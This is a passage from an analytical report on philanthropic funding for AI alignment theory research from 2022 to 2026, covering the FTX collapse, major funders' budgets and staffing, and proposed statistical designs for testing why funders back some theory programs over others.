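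Levine applied through an open call that gave people three weeks to send in proposals. The staff funded 69 of the more than 1,700 applications, or 4%. That is a lower success rate than at AISI's Alignment Project, though many of the applications had little to do with the fund's priorities. But reviewers thought about a fifth of the applications deserved fairly close consideration, and even at the height of the surge, the staff funded only 18% of those.

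The fund also gave more than 100 regrantors budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. Fund staff usually approved the regrantors' choices within 72 hours, after checking mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest. This system should have suited obscure theory, since a theorist had to convince only one regrantor. But by June more than half of the regrantors had made no grants, and together they had used only about $31 million of the more than $100 million set aside for them.

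The Future Fund's grant database went offline after the collapse, but an archived copy survives. A count of the fund's theory grants should start with that copy and include the small ones. For example, the fund gave Thomas Kwa $37,500 for "research on AI safety", which could mean mathematics or experiments.

### What the collapse removed

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. According to Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund*, the Future Fund's whole team resigned, saying the fund probably could not honour the grants it had committed to. The bankruptcy estate could also ask grantees to return money they had already received, and many had to return donations made after 11 August.

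The collapse also removed money that many people expected but nobody had promised. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* puts funding at several hundred million dollars a year less than was expected a year earlier. That shortfall is far more than FTX ever gave to AI safety, partly because it covers other causes too. A theorist who had left a job expecting a grant in 2023 could still have been in trouble, even if FTX had never funded them.

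ARC was in a much better position, because most of its $1.25 million was still unspent and other supporters were ready to fill the gap. It set aside the full amount until it could return the money, but said it might reconsider if FTX's customers unexpectedly recovered their losses another way. ARC thought the moral question was harder for organisations that had spent the money on projects they would not otherwise have started and were less likely to raise more.

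ARC's case suggests that timing matters less to a program with a well-known founder. Paul Christiano's organisation lost a grant about as large as everything else it is known to have received that year from a single funder. Its work continued, whereas a new group with an unknown founder might have closed.

Open Philanthropy may have supplied the replacement, since it gave ARC the same sum in November 2022. That month it also paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and effective altruism, and expected the pause to last about a month. It made exceptions for urgent grants and for money that its core grantees needed to avoid costly disruption. ARC was one of these exceptions if Open Philanthropy approved its grant after the pause began. The grant can't have been a replacement if Open Philanthropy approved it before FTX failed.

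### Short of money or short of staff?

Open Philanthropy said it would have to raise its bar for grants meant to benefit the long-term future because, without FTX, it would be choosing among many more applicants and could fund a smaller proportion of them. It also said that its available capital had fallen over the previous year, partly because Meta's share price had dropped, and that both its spending and the number of people seeking money had been growing. For these other reasons, the bar would probably have risen in late 2022 even if FTX had survived.

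Open Philanthropy was also very short-staffed. Ajeya Cotra began making its technical safety grants in November 2022, after the previous full-time team had left. For her first few months she worked full-time on applicants affected by the FTX collapse, most of them academics rather than independent organisations. After that, she spent much of her time on renewals and on proposals that existing advisors referred to her. In 2023 she was still the only person there working mainly on technical research grants, with one colleague due to join that October. She held off on an open call because she could not have kept up with the applications.

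Cotra said Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety. But she had a higher bar for funding new research organisations than for supporting the same people in other ways, particularly when the founders were young and inexperienced. Such grants often led to complications, and senior staff had not had time to settle on a policy. So a new theory group in 2023 would have struggled to get a decision from the richest funder in the field, even if somebody there liked its mathematics.

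The smaller funders were short of money. For years, grantmakers had told John Wentworth that they had more money than good projects, but by mid-2023 he had heard the opposite. In *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, he says that his evidence is mostly word of mouth, but the LTFF, which was paying for his research, could no longer afford everything it wanted to fund. He did not know whether the shortage would last, since researchers might have moved into alignment faster than donors, who would catch up later.

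The LTFF's figures support him. In September 2023 one of its managers expected a funding gap of $450,000 a month over the next six months. The fund granted $6.67 million that year, or about $560,000 a month, so the gap was roughly 80% of its average monthly grants. The LTFF also depended on Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 40% of its money in 2022, so a theorist who applied to both did not have two fully independent chances of funding.

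A funder's lack of money and lack of staff look much the same to an applicant, but they need different remedies. More donations would have helped the LTFF almost immediately, whereas Open Philanthropy needed to hire and train people who could judge the proposals.

### Total funding from 2023 to 2026

No reliable series covers the whole period. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* has estimates for 2023 and 2024, and *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* has estimates for 2025 and 2026, but they count different things. Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2024, $168 million, is more than two and a half times the estimate in the table below. Much of Coefficient Giving's apparent jump in 2025 therefore comes from a change in definition.

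| Funder | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, later Coefficient Giving | $46 million | $63.6 million | $400 million | $1 billion |
| SFF | $30 million | $13.2 million | $35 million | $30 million |
| LTFF | $4.3 million | $4 million | $3 million | No estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | $60 million | $350 million |
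| OpenAI Foundation | None | None | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | $30 million | $100 million |

The first three funders together spent about $80 million in both 2023 and 2024, but Open Philanthropy's spending grew by more than a third while SFF's fell by more than half. Whether a theorist saw growth or cuts in 2024 would therefore have depended on which of the two supported their work.

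*Historical EA funding data* (2025) compiles the published grants of several funders, adjusted for inflation. One reader calculated from it that grants for long-term causes fell by 13% between 2022 and 2024. But the compilation's listed sources don't include the Future Fund, so it leaves out money that disappeared after 2022. It also initially missed Open Philanthropy's unpublished grants, which made giving in later years look lower than it was. After adding more data, the compiler withdrew the conclusion that overall giving was declining.

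Funding has grown too much since then for differences in definition to explain. The bulletin's figures for all funders add up to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, although some money is counted twice because funders give through one another. The 2026 figures are also guesses. Longview's, for example, is double what it appeared to direct in the first half of the year. Even so, Coefficient Giving alone expects to spend about 30 times as much in 2026 as FTX gave to AI safety. It also has about 70 people working on the subject, though only some of them deal with research.

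### Good Ventures withdraws from some areas

In 2024 Good Ventures, which supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, decided to stop funding a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. It also stopped expanding into new causes by default. The areas people identified at the time included the possible moral status of AI systems and the welfare of insects and wild animals, but not alignment theory. However, Open Philanthropy said it would now set a higher bar for any grant that might take up Good Ventures' limited attention, and this could plausibly have included grants for unusual theory.

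People disagreed about the reason. A common view was that Dustin Moskovitz was protecting his reputation. Oliver Habryka, who had helped develop SFF's method, thought Moskovitz felt that each grant he didn't fully endorse used up social and political capital, and that he had little time to defend such grants. Another reader thought Moskovitz simply felt responsible for the results of his giving and didn't want to pay for work he didn't believe in.

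Moskovitz agreed that this was part of it. He said every cause took some of his energy, however small its budget, and that this was harder to justify when he lacked conviction. The attacks he had mentioned were mostly arguments with effective altruists about what he should fund. He also connected his frustration to FTX. While the Future Fund existed, he had felt the field was gaining more large donors, and the fund's collapse left him worried again about being almost the only one.

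If reputation was the main concern, theoretical research that sounds strange to outsiders would be at risk even if it was good. If conviction mattered more, its funding would depend on whether anybody could persuade Moskovitz and Tuna. Open Philanthropy's two grants to Timaeus in January 2025 show that the new policy did not rule out unfamiliar mathematics, at least when it concerned neural networks. In October 2025 Good Ventures became open again to funding work on the moral status of AI systems and a few other areas.

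The withdrawal could still have hurt theory indirectly. Lightspeed Grants had helped fund several theory groups in 2023, and Habryka said he had stopped working on it largely because Open Philanthropy had cut its support for much of his organisation's work. He had an obvious stake in the dispute, but Moskovitz replied that he was sorry if Open Philanthropy had discouraged attempts to bring in other donors.

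### Timaeus and other awkward cases

Timaeus fits the simple timing explanation badly, since it raised nearly all of its initial budget in mid-2023, when Wentworth thought grantmakers had run short of money. Orthogonal, whose program was much further from deep learning, did even better than Timaeus with SFF and Lightspeed later that year.

The explanation is stronger when applied to each funder separately. SFF spent more than twice as much on AI safety in 2023 as in 2024, so both programs sought its funding in a year when it was spending more. Manifund was also new in 2023, and its regrantors were looking for projects. Timaeus could get started there with a grant that most large funders would have considered too small to process.

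Manifund grew partly out of the funding surge. Its founder, Austin Chen, came from Manifold Markets, a forecasting company in which the Future Fund had invested $1 million through its regranting program. FTX's money was gone by 2023, but regranting continued at Manifund on a much smaller scale.

Open Philanthropy's delay also fits this version. Funding Timaeus meant making a grant to a new organisation with young founders, the kind of grant Cotra had least time for in 2023. By January 2025 Open Philanthropy had more staff and could handle the grant, but Timaeus also had results, so we can't tell whether the funder had been waiting for evidence or for staff time to assess the proposal.

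If we treat each funder separately, the timing explanation could end up fitting every grant, because nearly every grant comes from a funder that had money at the time. To avoid this, we should measure a funder's capacity without looking at the grant we want to explain, for example by its spending on all other AI safety programs that year and the number of staff reviewing proposals. The timing explanation would gain support if the same program had more success with a funder in years when the funder had more capacity.

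Even then, it could not explain why a funder backs one program and not another in the same round. In 2022 the Future Fund gave money to Levine and turned down most of those who applied with him, so something about him or his proposal must have made the difference.

### Does scarcity favour theory close to deep learning?

Timing could also affect how much closeness to deep learning matters, making it more important when money is short. A funder with plenty of money can take a chance on theory far from deep learning, while one that has to cut may keep the programs it finds easiest to defend.

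This could happen even if the funder's preferences never changed. Suppose the funder scores proposals, and theory close to deep learning averages half a point more than distant theory, with the scores in each group following a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. If the bar is at the average score for distant theory, 69% of the near proposals and 50% of the distant ones pass. If the funder raises the bar by 1.5 points, 16% and 7% pass. Raising the bar therefore makes near proposals 2.4 times as likely to pass as distant ones, up from 1.4 times.

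The gap has shrunk from 19 to 9 percentage points. An analyst could cite the ratio to argue that scarcity hurts distant theory, or the difference to argue that it doesn't, so analysts should choose the measure before seeing the data.

A simple test would compare both groups before and after November 2022. The invented numbers below show two versions of what happened afterwards. The funder makes the same awards in both, but the number of distant theorists who apply differs.

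| | Before the collapse | After, if more distant theorists apply | After, if many give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near theory: awards and applications | 12 of 30 (40%) | 9 of 36 (25%) | 9 of 36 (25%) |
| Distant theory: awards and applications | 6 of 15 (40%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Distant theory's share of awards | 33% | 18% | 18% |

Distant theory's share of awards fell from 33% to 18%, but whether the funder had turned against it depends on how many people applied. If there were 20 distant applications, their success rate fell by 30 percentage points, compared with 15 for near theory, which would mean the funder had turned against distant theory. If there were only eight, both groups' success rates fell equally, and distant theory lost ground only because fewer people applied. Theorists may well have been discouraged from applying, since many had heard that money was short.

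The Future Fund's published figures aren't enough to fill in the first column. They list 15 AI awards from the open call but don't break down the more than 1,700 applications by cause. Another possible difficulty is that, by Cotra's account, the academics FTX had funded came to Open Philanthropy all at once. If most of them worked on machine learning, the number of strong near applications would have jumped for reasons unrelated to the funder's taste.

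OpenAI also released ChatGPT in November 2022. Any shift towards neural networks afterwards might therefore be a response to new evidence that language models mattered, in which case it would have happened even if FTX had not collapsed. Comparing funders that lost different amounts of money could help separate the two explanations, since all of them saw the same advances in AI. If only the funders with the tightest budgets shifted towards neural networks, scarcity would be the better explanation.

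If scarce funding hurts distant theory, new money should help it, so the years when funding was plentiful offer a rough check. In 2026 Moskovitz joined Jaan Tallinn as a donor to the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which lists an amount from each. The table assumes that the amounts are listed in the same order as the donors.

| Recipient | Closeness to deep learning | Tallinn | Moskovitz |
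|---|---|---|---|
| Dovetail, an agent foundations group | Distant | $19,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | Distant | $65,000 | $435,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network, technical research | Distant | $37,000 | $166,000 |
| Simplex | Near | $250,000 | $397,000 |
| Timaeus | Near | $369,000, plus a matching pledge of up to $316,000 | $144,000 |

About $1.6 million of Moskovitz's money went to the three distant programs, roughly three times what went to the two near ones. He is also the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, whose staff had set a high bar for research on agency a year earlier. His money therefore went to very different theoretical work when different grantmakers recommended the grants. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that he avoids agent foundations to protect his reputation, though the split may have resulted more from SFF's software than from either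 donor's wishes.

More money did not help every distant program. The Eisenstat Research Program received $593,000 from SFF in 2025 and $500,000 in 2026. Wentworth received $258,000 in 2025, and Kosoy's group, CORAL, received $140,000. Neither appears in the 2026 list, though they may not have applied.

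## Evidence that could separate the explanations

Even if SFF confirmed that it had refused to fund John Wentworth or Kosoy's group in 2026, that wouldn't show why. The recommenders might have thought the theory too far from neural networks, found it too hard to judge, or preferred other founders.

Published grants have a similar weakness. If two explanations make a grant equally likely, the grant is no reason to prefer either. Timaeus, for example, scored high on closeness to deep learning, interpretability fit and Daniel Murfet's personal standing, so three explanations predicted its January 2025 grants.

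Funders' own conditions make the explanations harder to separate. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy preferred agency research with some connection to experiments and required applicants to have a strong record of progress on philosophically difficult subjects. People proposing entirely new ways to align superintelligence also needed a strong record, plus a good case that the main problems were tractable and offered some real-world feedback. A grant to an applicant who met all these conditions would fit several explanations at once.

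### Cases on which the explanations disagree

The table covers four kinds of application that would be more informative. Each is typical in every respect its heading doesn't mention. "Better" and "worse" compare its chances of funding with those of a typical application, and "average" means the explanation gives no reason to expect a difference.

| Explanation | Famous theorist far from deep learning | Unknown founders close to deep learning | Distant theory with dated theorems | Theory of networks with no use for interpretability |
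|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to deep learning | Worse | Better | Worse | Better |
| Interpretability fit | Worse | Average | Worse | Worse |
| Track record | Better | Worse | Average | Average |
| Milestones | Average | Average | Better | Average |
| Grantmakers' background | Better if a reader knows the theorist's field | Better if a reader knows machine learning | Better if a reader can follow the proofs | Better if a reader knows learning theory |
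| Timing | Better when money is plentiful | Better when money is plentiful | Better when money is plentiful | Better when money is plentiful |

The cases of the famous theorist and the unknown founders are useful for comparing closeness with track record, because the two explanations predict opposite outcomes in each case. None of the four cases can test the timing explanation, which predicts the same outcome in all of them. Testing the effect of grantmakers' backgrounds would require different grantmakers to review similar proposals.

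A few real awards come close to these cases. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, economists who won an Alignment Project award, hold named chairs at Yale and MIT. Track record predicted their award, though closeness didn't. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, who won another, will test whether their training method can steer a network towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. UK AISI's description of the project includes no interpretability aim, so closeness predicted this award better than interpretability fit did. But both researchers work at Stanford, and a funder impressed by their standing might have backed them on almost any topic.

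The other two cases are harder to find. Timaeus in 2023 came close to being an unknown group working near deep learning, but it had Murfet. None of the grants recorded here went to theory that was far from deep learning and had dated theorems.

### How much one grant should change the odds

Suppose an analyst is undecided about whether closeness or track record better explains a funder's choices. A famous theorist far from deep learning applies. Before hearing the result, the analyst judges that the theorist would have a 60% chance if track record drove the funder's decisions and a 20% chance if closeness did. The theorist gets the grant. By Bayes's rule,

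new odds = old odds × (0.60 ÷ 0.20) = 1 × 3 = 3

The odds are now 3 to 1 in favour of the track-record explanation, a probability of 75%. Three such grants, if independent, would give odds of 27 to 1 (3 × 3 × 3), a probability of about 96%.

These percentages are assumptions, and the analyst has to set them before learning the outcome, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a favourite explanation predicted the grant. The odds after a grant depend on the ratio of the percentages, so 15% and 5%, which are closer to success rates in open competitions, would also give 3 to 1. A refusal would then change the odds very little, because the theorist would probably have failed under either explanation (85% and 95%). With chances of 60% and 20%, a refusal would halve the odds.

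An analyst who sees only successes will therefore be overconfident. Suppose six famous theorists apply, with the original chances of 60% and 20%, and three get grants. The three grants multiply the odds by 27 and the three refusals divide them by 8, leaving odds of about 3.4 to 1. An analyst with only the list of grants would report 27 to 1.

Funders who copy each other cause a similar error. Suppose a second and a third funder each copy the first funder half the time and otherwise decide for themselves. Once the first funder has made a grant, each of the others has an 80% chance of also making one if track record is the right explanation (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) and a 60% chance if closeness is the right explanation (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). Each later grant multiplies the odds in favor of track record by only 1.33, so all three grants together give odds of about 5 to 1. If the later funders always copy,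 the odds stay at 3 to 1.

Funders sometimes rely on each other's judgments. EA Funds' *December 2021* (2021) records a $44,552 grant to people working on AI safety infrastructure, one of whom already had money from Open Philanthropy. The EA Infrastructure Fund had referred the grant to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which funded it "largely on their recommendation". One funder's refusal can also influence another. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* describes an applicant whom another grantmaker had already turned down. An LTFF manager asked why and heard of serious doubts about the project leader's professional competence.

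The Alignment Project has fifteen named partners besides AISI, including ARIA, Anthropic and Microsoft. An award from the project should not be counted as sixteen separate endorsements, and may amount to only one. OpenAI said its money would not influence how the project chose its grantees, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The economists' award is therefore not evidence of whether OpenAI likes their theory, although the company said it wanted to support research that would matter even if today's dominant methods stopped scaling.

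### Ways to get better evidence

Waiting for more public grants would be slow, and new grants would leave the same gaps in the evidence as old ones. Researchers could learn more by reading funders' files or working with grantmakers.

| Design | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scored applications, including rejections | Which features go with funding among everyone who applied | Applications may differ in ways that nobody scored |
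| Fictitious proposals whose features vary independently | How far each feature changes a grantmaker's judgement | Grantmakers may judge differently when no money is at stake |
| Reviews with founders' names hidden | How much knowing the founder adds to the written plan | Reviewers may guess the names |
| Decisions before and after staff changes | Whether a funder's choices depend on who makes them | Budgets, scope and applicants often change at the same time |
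| Renewals after missed milestones | Whether funders enforce dated promises | Teams that miss targets may also be weaker in other ways |

#### Scored applications

The best existing model comes from ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds risky energy research. Outside experts score each full proposal from 1 to 5 on impact, technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan, but the agency's program directors choose the projects themselves. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, analysed 1,216 proposals, of which the agency had selected 31%. They compared each proposal only with others in the same technical program, so differences in generosity between programs could not distort the result.

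At ARPA-E, scores for merit and impact predicted selection, while scores for qualifications and management had little or no relationship to selection. If a team's qualifications are a fair proxy for its track record, this is evidence against the track record explanation there. But the agency invites full proposals only after reading short concept papers, and poorly qualified teams may have dropped out at that stage.

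At ARPA-E, an extra point on a proposal's average score raised its chance of selection by about 19 percentage points, but the scores explained only a small part of the decisions. Roughly half of the funded projects scored too low to have been chosen by rank alone. Among proposals with the same average, directors tended to choose those on which reviewers disagreed, especially those with at least one enthusiastic reviewer. MIRI's 2017 grant also owed much to one enthusiast. An alignment study should therefore keep every reviewer's score, because an average would hide this effect. It should also keep the written comments, since several ARPA-E directors said they ignored the scores and read the comments instead.

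The LTFF has records that could help separate the explanations. According to *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, one manager scored each application from −5 to +5, others could add scores, and the fund approved applications whose average score beat a threshold. The scores show how much the managers liked an application but not why, so two outsiders would still have to read the applications and rate them for closeness, track record and the other factors.

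The file would also allow an unusually direct test of timing. The funding threshold varied between 2.0 and 2.5 before rising to 2.9, so an application that averaged 2.7 would have been funded earlier but not after the rise. If the managers hadn't changed how they scored, the number of theory proposals that scored between the old and new thresholds would show how many failed only because money had become scarcer.

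A record of rejected proposals also needs to include the reason for each rejection. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), from the small grants program run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists several reasons for turning down good ideas, including conflicts of interest, a lack of money, and the organisers' inability to evaluate a proposal deeply enough to feel comfortable funding it. A study that treated all of these as judgments of the research would blame the topic for unrelated problems, or miss the cases in which the funder could not judge it.

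#### Fictitious proposals

Researchers could use invented proposals to vary separately the features that are mixed together in real ones. They could write 16 short proposals covering every combination of four features: close to deep learning or far from it, useful for interpretability or not, eminent founders or unknown ones, and dated results or none. If 20 grantmakers scored all 16, there would be 320 scores, and each feature would appear in half of them. This exercise could test four explanations, and a fifth if the researchers also recorded what each grantmaker had studied.

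Some combinations would be hard to make believable, particularly a theory that is far from neural networks yet useful for explaining their internal workings. Fame is also hard to invent. A proposal can mention an unnamed Fields Medalist, but a grantmaker's opinion of a real one may depend on years of conversation. Sending funders fake applications would avoid artificial judgements, but it would deceive very small teams and waste their time. It would be better to ask grantmakers to take part knowingly, even though some may give the answers they think they should.

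The LTFF has already written proposals rather like this. *The grant decision boundary* presents nine fictionalised applications close to the fund's threshold, each with a plan, an amount and a summary of the applicant's achievements. They include $65,000 for a benchmark of goal-directed behaviour in language models and $6,000 for replacing parts of a network's description with readable programs. None of the nine is mainly mathematical. The post doesn't reveal which ones the managers accepted. Even if it did, the list couldn't separate the explanations, because topic, budget and experience all vary between applications.

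#### Hidden names

Hiding the founders' names from reviewers tests the influence of track record more directly. If a famous theorist's proposal gets a much lower score without the name, the reviewers were relying on more than the written plan. This needn't be favouritism, since a difficult project may be sensible only for someone who has done similar work.

*An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* used 1,200 NIH applications: 400 from Black investigators, 400 matched applications from White investigators, and 400 chosen at random from White investigators. Reviewers judged the applications both in their usual form and with identifying details removed. Removing these details made applicants harder to identify, but reviewers still sometimes guessed correctly.

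Redacting identifying details from grant applications halved the gap between the average scores of White and Black applicants, according to an assessment published with *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*. Only the White applicants' scores changed. This suggests that identifying details had been raising some applicants' scores more than lowering others', and a famous name might work the same way in alignment theory.

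Hiding applicants' names from reviewers suits some alignment funders much better than others. Any informed reader would recognise a proposal to extend infra-Bayesianism as the work of Kosoy or someone close to her. AISI could hide identities more successfully in its first round because it had hundreds of applicants from many disciplines. Reviewers should also record who they think each applicant is, so that the analyst can check whether hiding the names worked.

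#### Staff changes

The closure of the LTFF allows a before-and-after comparison with the Transformative AI Fund, but a poor one, because the new fund has a new team, a somewhat different scope and about $1 million to start with. It expects most grants to be under $150,000. If it funds less agent foundations work than the LTFF did, the reason could be the new staff, the smaller budget or the different applicants. Giving What We Can, a non-profit that advises donors, had evaluated the LTFF but decided that it couldn't rely on that evaluation for the new fund (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, 2026).

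EA Funds said the new fund would support work on biological and nuclear risks only where they involved AI, partly because its staff had limited expertise in those areas. This supports the competence version of the background explanation, but it isn't evidence of how the fund will treat mathematics.

Following the people who left might be more useful. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says that some LTFF managers planned to continue part-time at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons. If managers keep favouring the same kinds of theory under new rules and with different donors, their judgement probably matters. If their choices soon resemble those of their new colleagues, the institution probably matters more. The LTFF also changed chairs, and *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* gives the departing chair's history of the fund, which would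 help a researcher date such changes.

Fixed terms would allow better comparisons. ARPA-E hires program directors for three years at a time, so many leave because their term is over rather than over a disagreement about research. But each director also designs a new program with its own technical targets, which makes their decisions harder to compare. An alignment funder could avoid this by keeping the same call for proposals when a new person takes over and having both people score some of the same applications.

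#### Missed milestones

Deadlines matter little unless funders react when a team misses them. ARPA-E's staff can end, shorten, shrink or extend projects after they begin. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found that staff often made such changes, especially to timelines, and responded more strongly to poor performance than to good. Among 165 completed projects in the later ARPA-E study, average length grew from 2.2 years to 2.7, and average award from $2.14 million to $2.38 million.

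Projects whose time or money was cut also produced fewer short-term results than projects of similar final size. The cuts may have caused this, or staff may have cut projects that were already failing. An alignment study would face the same difficulty, since a team that misses its targets may have chosen a bad problem or lost its best researcher. Comparing teams that received similar initial scores and proposed similarly difficult work would help.

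A team's results and its punctuality also need separate scores, because a funder may judge results strictly while caring very little about dates. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* says that mediocre results from an earlier grant were perhaps the most common reason for rejection on its list. A useful comparison is between a team that missed its deadline but found something important and a team that delivered a dull result on time. The milestones explanation predicts that funders will prefer the second team, and most rival explanations don't. Timaeus resembles the first team, and funders kept backing it.

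### How many applications a study needs

About 7.5% of applicants to the Alignment Project won awards, or 60 of 800. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether some feature, such as closeness to deep learning, doubles that rate to 15%. The usual approximation for the number of applications needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two funding rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of wrongly finding a difference to 5% when the feature has no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 0.075 and 0.15, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1969 ÷ 0.0056, or about 275. A slightly more exact formula gives 278, so the researcher should plan for about 280 applications with the feature and 280 without it. On average, funders would approve 42 of one group and 21 of the other.

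Smaller effects need far more data. To detect a rise from 7.5% to 10%, the researcher would need about 2,000 applications in each group.

A dozen public cases are far too few to separate the explanations. Suppose there are six programs close to deep learning and six far from it, and funders back five of the first group and one of the second. This apparently strong preference could be due to chance, because six grants given to programs at random would produce a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, about 8% of the time. The programs also differ in founders, milestones and dates, and a dozen is too few to adjust for even one of these.

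AISI's application records could nearly be enough to show whether applications close to deep learning succeed more often. If half of the 800 applications were close to deep learning and 10% of those succeeded, compared with 5% of the rest, AISI would have made 60 awards. A study would have about a 77% chance of detecting that difference. The chance would be lower if one kind of application greatly outnumbered the other.

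The LTFF's files are large but more mixed, covering many subjects besides alignment. Bergal (2023) reports an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. That makes just over 1,000 in the year and a half before 2023. If a tenth of applications concerned alignment theory, collecting 560 of those would require 5,600 applications, or more than five years' worth at 90 a month. Several funds would have to pool their files. The researcher could also include all technical alignment research, which would provide more applications but make the answer less specific to theory. Pooling helps only if the funds judged separately, since one proposal sent to three funds doesn't provide three independent observations.

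### Effects at different stages

A study of only one funding stage would miss two of the three explanations if closeness influences who applies, track record determines who is shortlisted, and milestones affect renewals.

*Institute and Center Award Rates and Funding Disparities* (2020) gives an example from the NIH, where Black applicants win grants less often than White applicants. Black applicants were more likely to propose topics with low funding rates. Topic choice had little or no effect on whether reviewers selected an application for discussion, but it accounted for over 20% of the gap in funding afterwards. This was mainly because these topics went to NIH institutes that funded a smaller share of their applications, not because reviewers disliked the topics.

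Similarly, agent foundations might have a low overall success rate because its researchers mostly apply to funders with little money, even if every funder treats them fairly. An analyst who pooled all the applications would see a penalty for distant theory that no grantmaker had imposed. Comparing applications within each funder would remove that penalty, but it would also hide a real disadvantage for the theorists, who would still be funded less often.

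Studying only shortlisted applicants can reverse the apparent effect of a theorist's subject on funding. Suppose 400 theorists apply. Half work close to deep learning and half far from it, and half of each group are well known. The shortlisters reject the 100 distant theorists who aren't well known and keep everyone else. The final panel ignores the subject, funding 60% of the well-known theorists and 30% of the others. The distant theorists then have a higher funding rate than the close ones on the shortlist (60% against 45%) but a lower rate among all applicants (30% against 45%).

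Among all applicants, 30% of theorists whose work is distant from deep learning win funding, compared with 45% of the rest. The shortlist alone makes it seem that the funder prefers distant theory, since 60% of the distant theorists on it win, compared with 45% of those close to deep learning. This is just because the only distant theorists shortlisted were famous ones.

Open Philanthropy's 2025 funding call could have produced a pattern like this, because it required a strong track record from people studying agency but not from theorists studying how neural networks generalise. Its successful applicants in agency research should therefore have had stronger track records than those in network theory. Comparing the two groups' results after the grants would exaggerate how well distant theory does, unless the comparison included the people whom the requirement had excluded or discouraged.

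Grant sizes and renewals need separate analyses too. A researcher could first compare funded with unfunded applicants, then compare grant sizes among the funded ones, adjusting for how much each requested. For renewals, the researcher would have to account for some unsuccessful programs having stopped applying.

### Perceived merit as a common cause

Funders say they back research because they think it is good, and that opinion could underlie several of the six explanations rather than be a seventh. A grantmaker who admires a research plan may describe it as practical, think more highly of its founders and forgive a missed deadline. If someone studying funding decisions later asks that grantmaker to score the program, the scores for closeness, track record and milestones may all partly reflect the same good opinion.

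The merit of a research problem can also explain why teams with good track records get more funding, without any halo effect. A promising problem attracts able people and gives them more to publish, so a funder who looked only at the problem would still give more money to these teams.

The natural remedy is to compare programs that the funder thinks equally good. The table shows invented results for 200 applications.

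| Funder's opinion | Close to deep learning | Far from deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 36 of 60 funded | 12 of 20 funded |
| Weak | 4 of 40 funded | 8 of 80 funded |
| All applications | 40 of 100 funded | 20 of 100 funded |

The funder supports 60% of the proposals it considers strong and 10% of those it considers weak, whatever their subject. It supports programs close to deep learning twice as often overall, but closeness appears to make no difference among proposals it considers equally strong.

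These figures have two possible explanations. The best researchers may happen to work on neural networks, and the funder would be equally keen on their work if it concerned idealised agents, in which case closeness explains none of the difference. Alternatively, the two groups of researchers may be equally good, but the funder rates proposals highly largely because they concern neural networks. Closeness then explains the whole difference, and adjusting for merit removes the effect the researcher wanted to measure.

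Splitting merit into two questions would help settle this, whereas more applications of the same kind would not. In its 2016 review of MIRI, Open Philanthropy had outside mathematicians judge the quality of the work and grantmakers judge how likely it was to reduce risk. If programs close to deep learning scored higher only on reducing risk, closeness would be part of what the funder meant by merit. If they also scored higher with the mathematicians, some of their advantage would come from better work.

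Fictitious proposals would separate the two explanations more clearly. A researcher could write two equally good plans, one for a theory of networks and one for a theory of agents, with founders of equal standing. If grantmakers scored the first much higher on merit, the subject must have influenced their judgment. Matching the quality of plans in such different fields would be difficult, though, and outside mathematicians would have to check them before grantmakers saw them.

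### What funders have released

No alignment funder seems to have published a full set of scored applications that includes the ones it rejected, and nobody seems to have applied any of these designs to theoretical alignment programs. The public databases mostly list awards. Manifund's *Trace*, for example, gathers AI safety grants from public sources. Manifund's separate record of its regrantors' reasons is better than most for studying individual judgement, but it leaves out the projects they considered but didn't fund.

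A recent $1 million funding round for work on existential risk from AI made most applications public, so outsiders could compare successful and unsuccessful proposals. But reviewers could see one another's scores, so any agreement between them may not have been independent. The grants were also only $5,000 to $50,000, which makes them weak evidence of how funders choose a program to support for years.

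Outside evaluators have examined funders for a different purpose. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) recommended the LTFF as a top-rated fund. Giving What We Can was assessing whether donors should give through the fund, and a fund can merit a recommendation regardless of which kinds of mathematical research it prefers to support. In 2026 Giving What We Can hoped to evaluate several more funders working on catastrophic risks, but only one of the eight it approached was available and ready, and that one dealt with nuclear weapons.

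Confidentiality is an obstacle, but ARPA-E let Goldstein and Kearney assemble their data during two visits to the agency and remove identifying details before taking anything away. Alignment theory is such a small field that a proposal's subject could identify its author, so funders might do better to withhold the proposal texts and release only the ratings, decisions and dates. Even those could be revealing for a theory that only one group works on.

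The Transformative AI Fund could begin reporting the theory applications it refuses sooner than most funders, because it has few established practices to change. It plans to publish quarterly reports that break down its grants by cause and size, the first before the end of 2026. It has also agreed to an evaluation by Giving What We Can in early 2027. Adding the number of theory applications it refused, and the reasons for each refusal, would require a few more columns in those reports.
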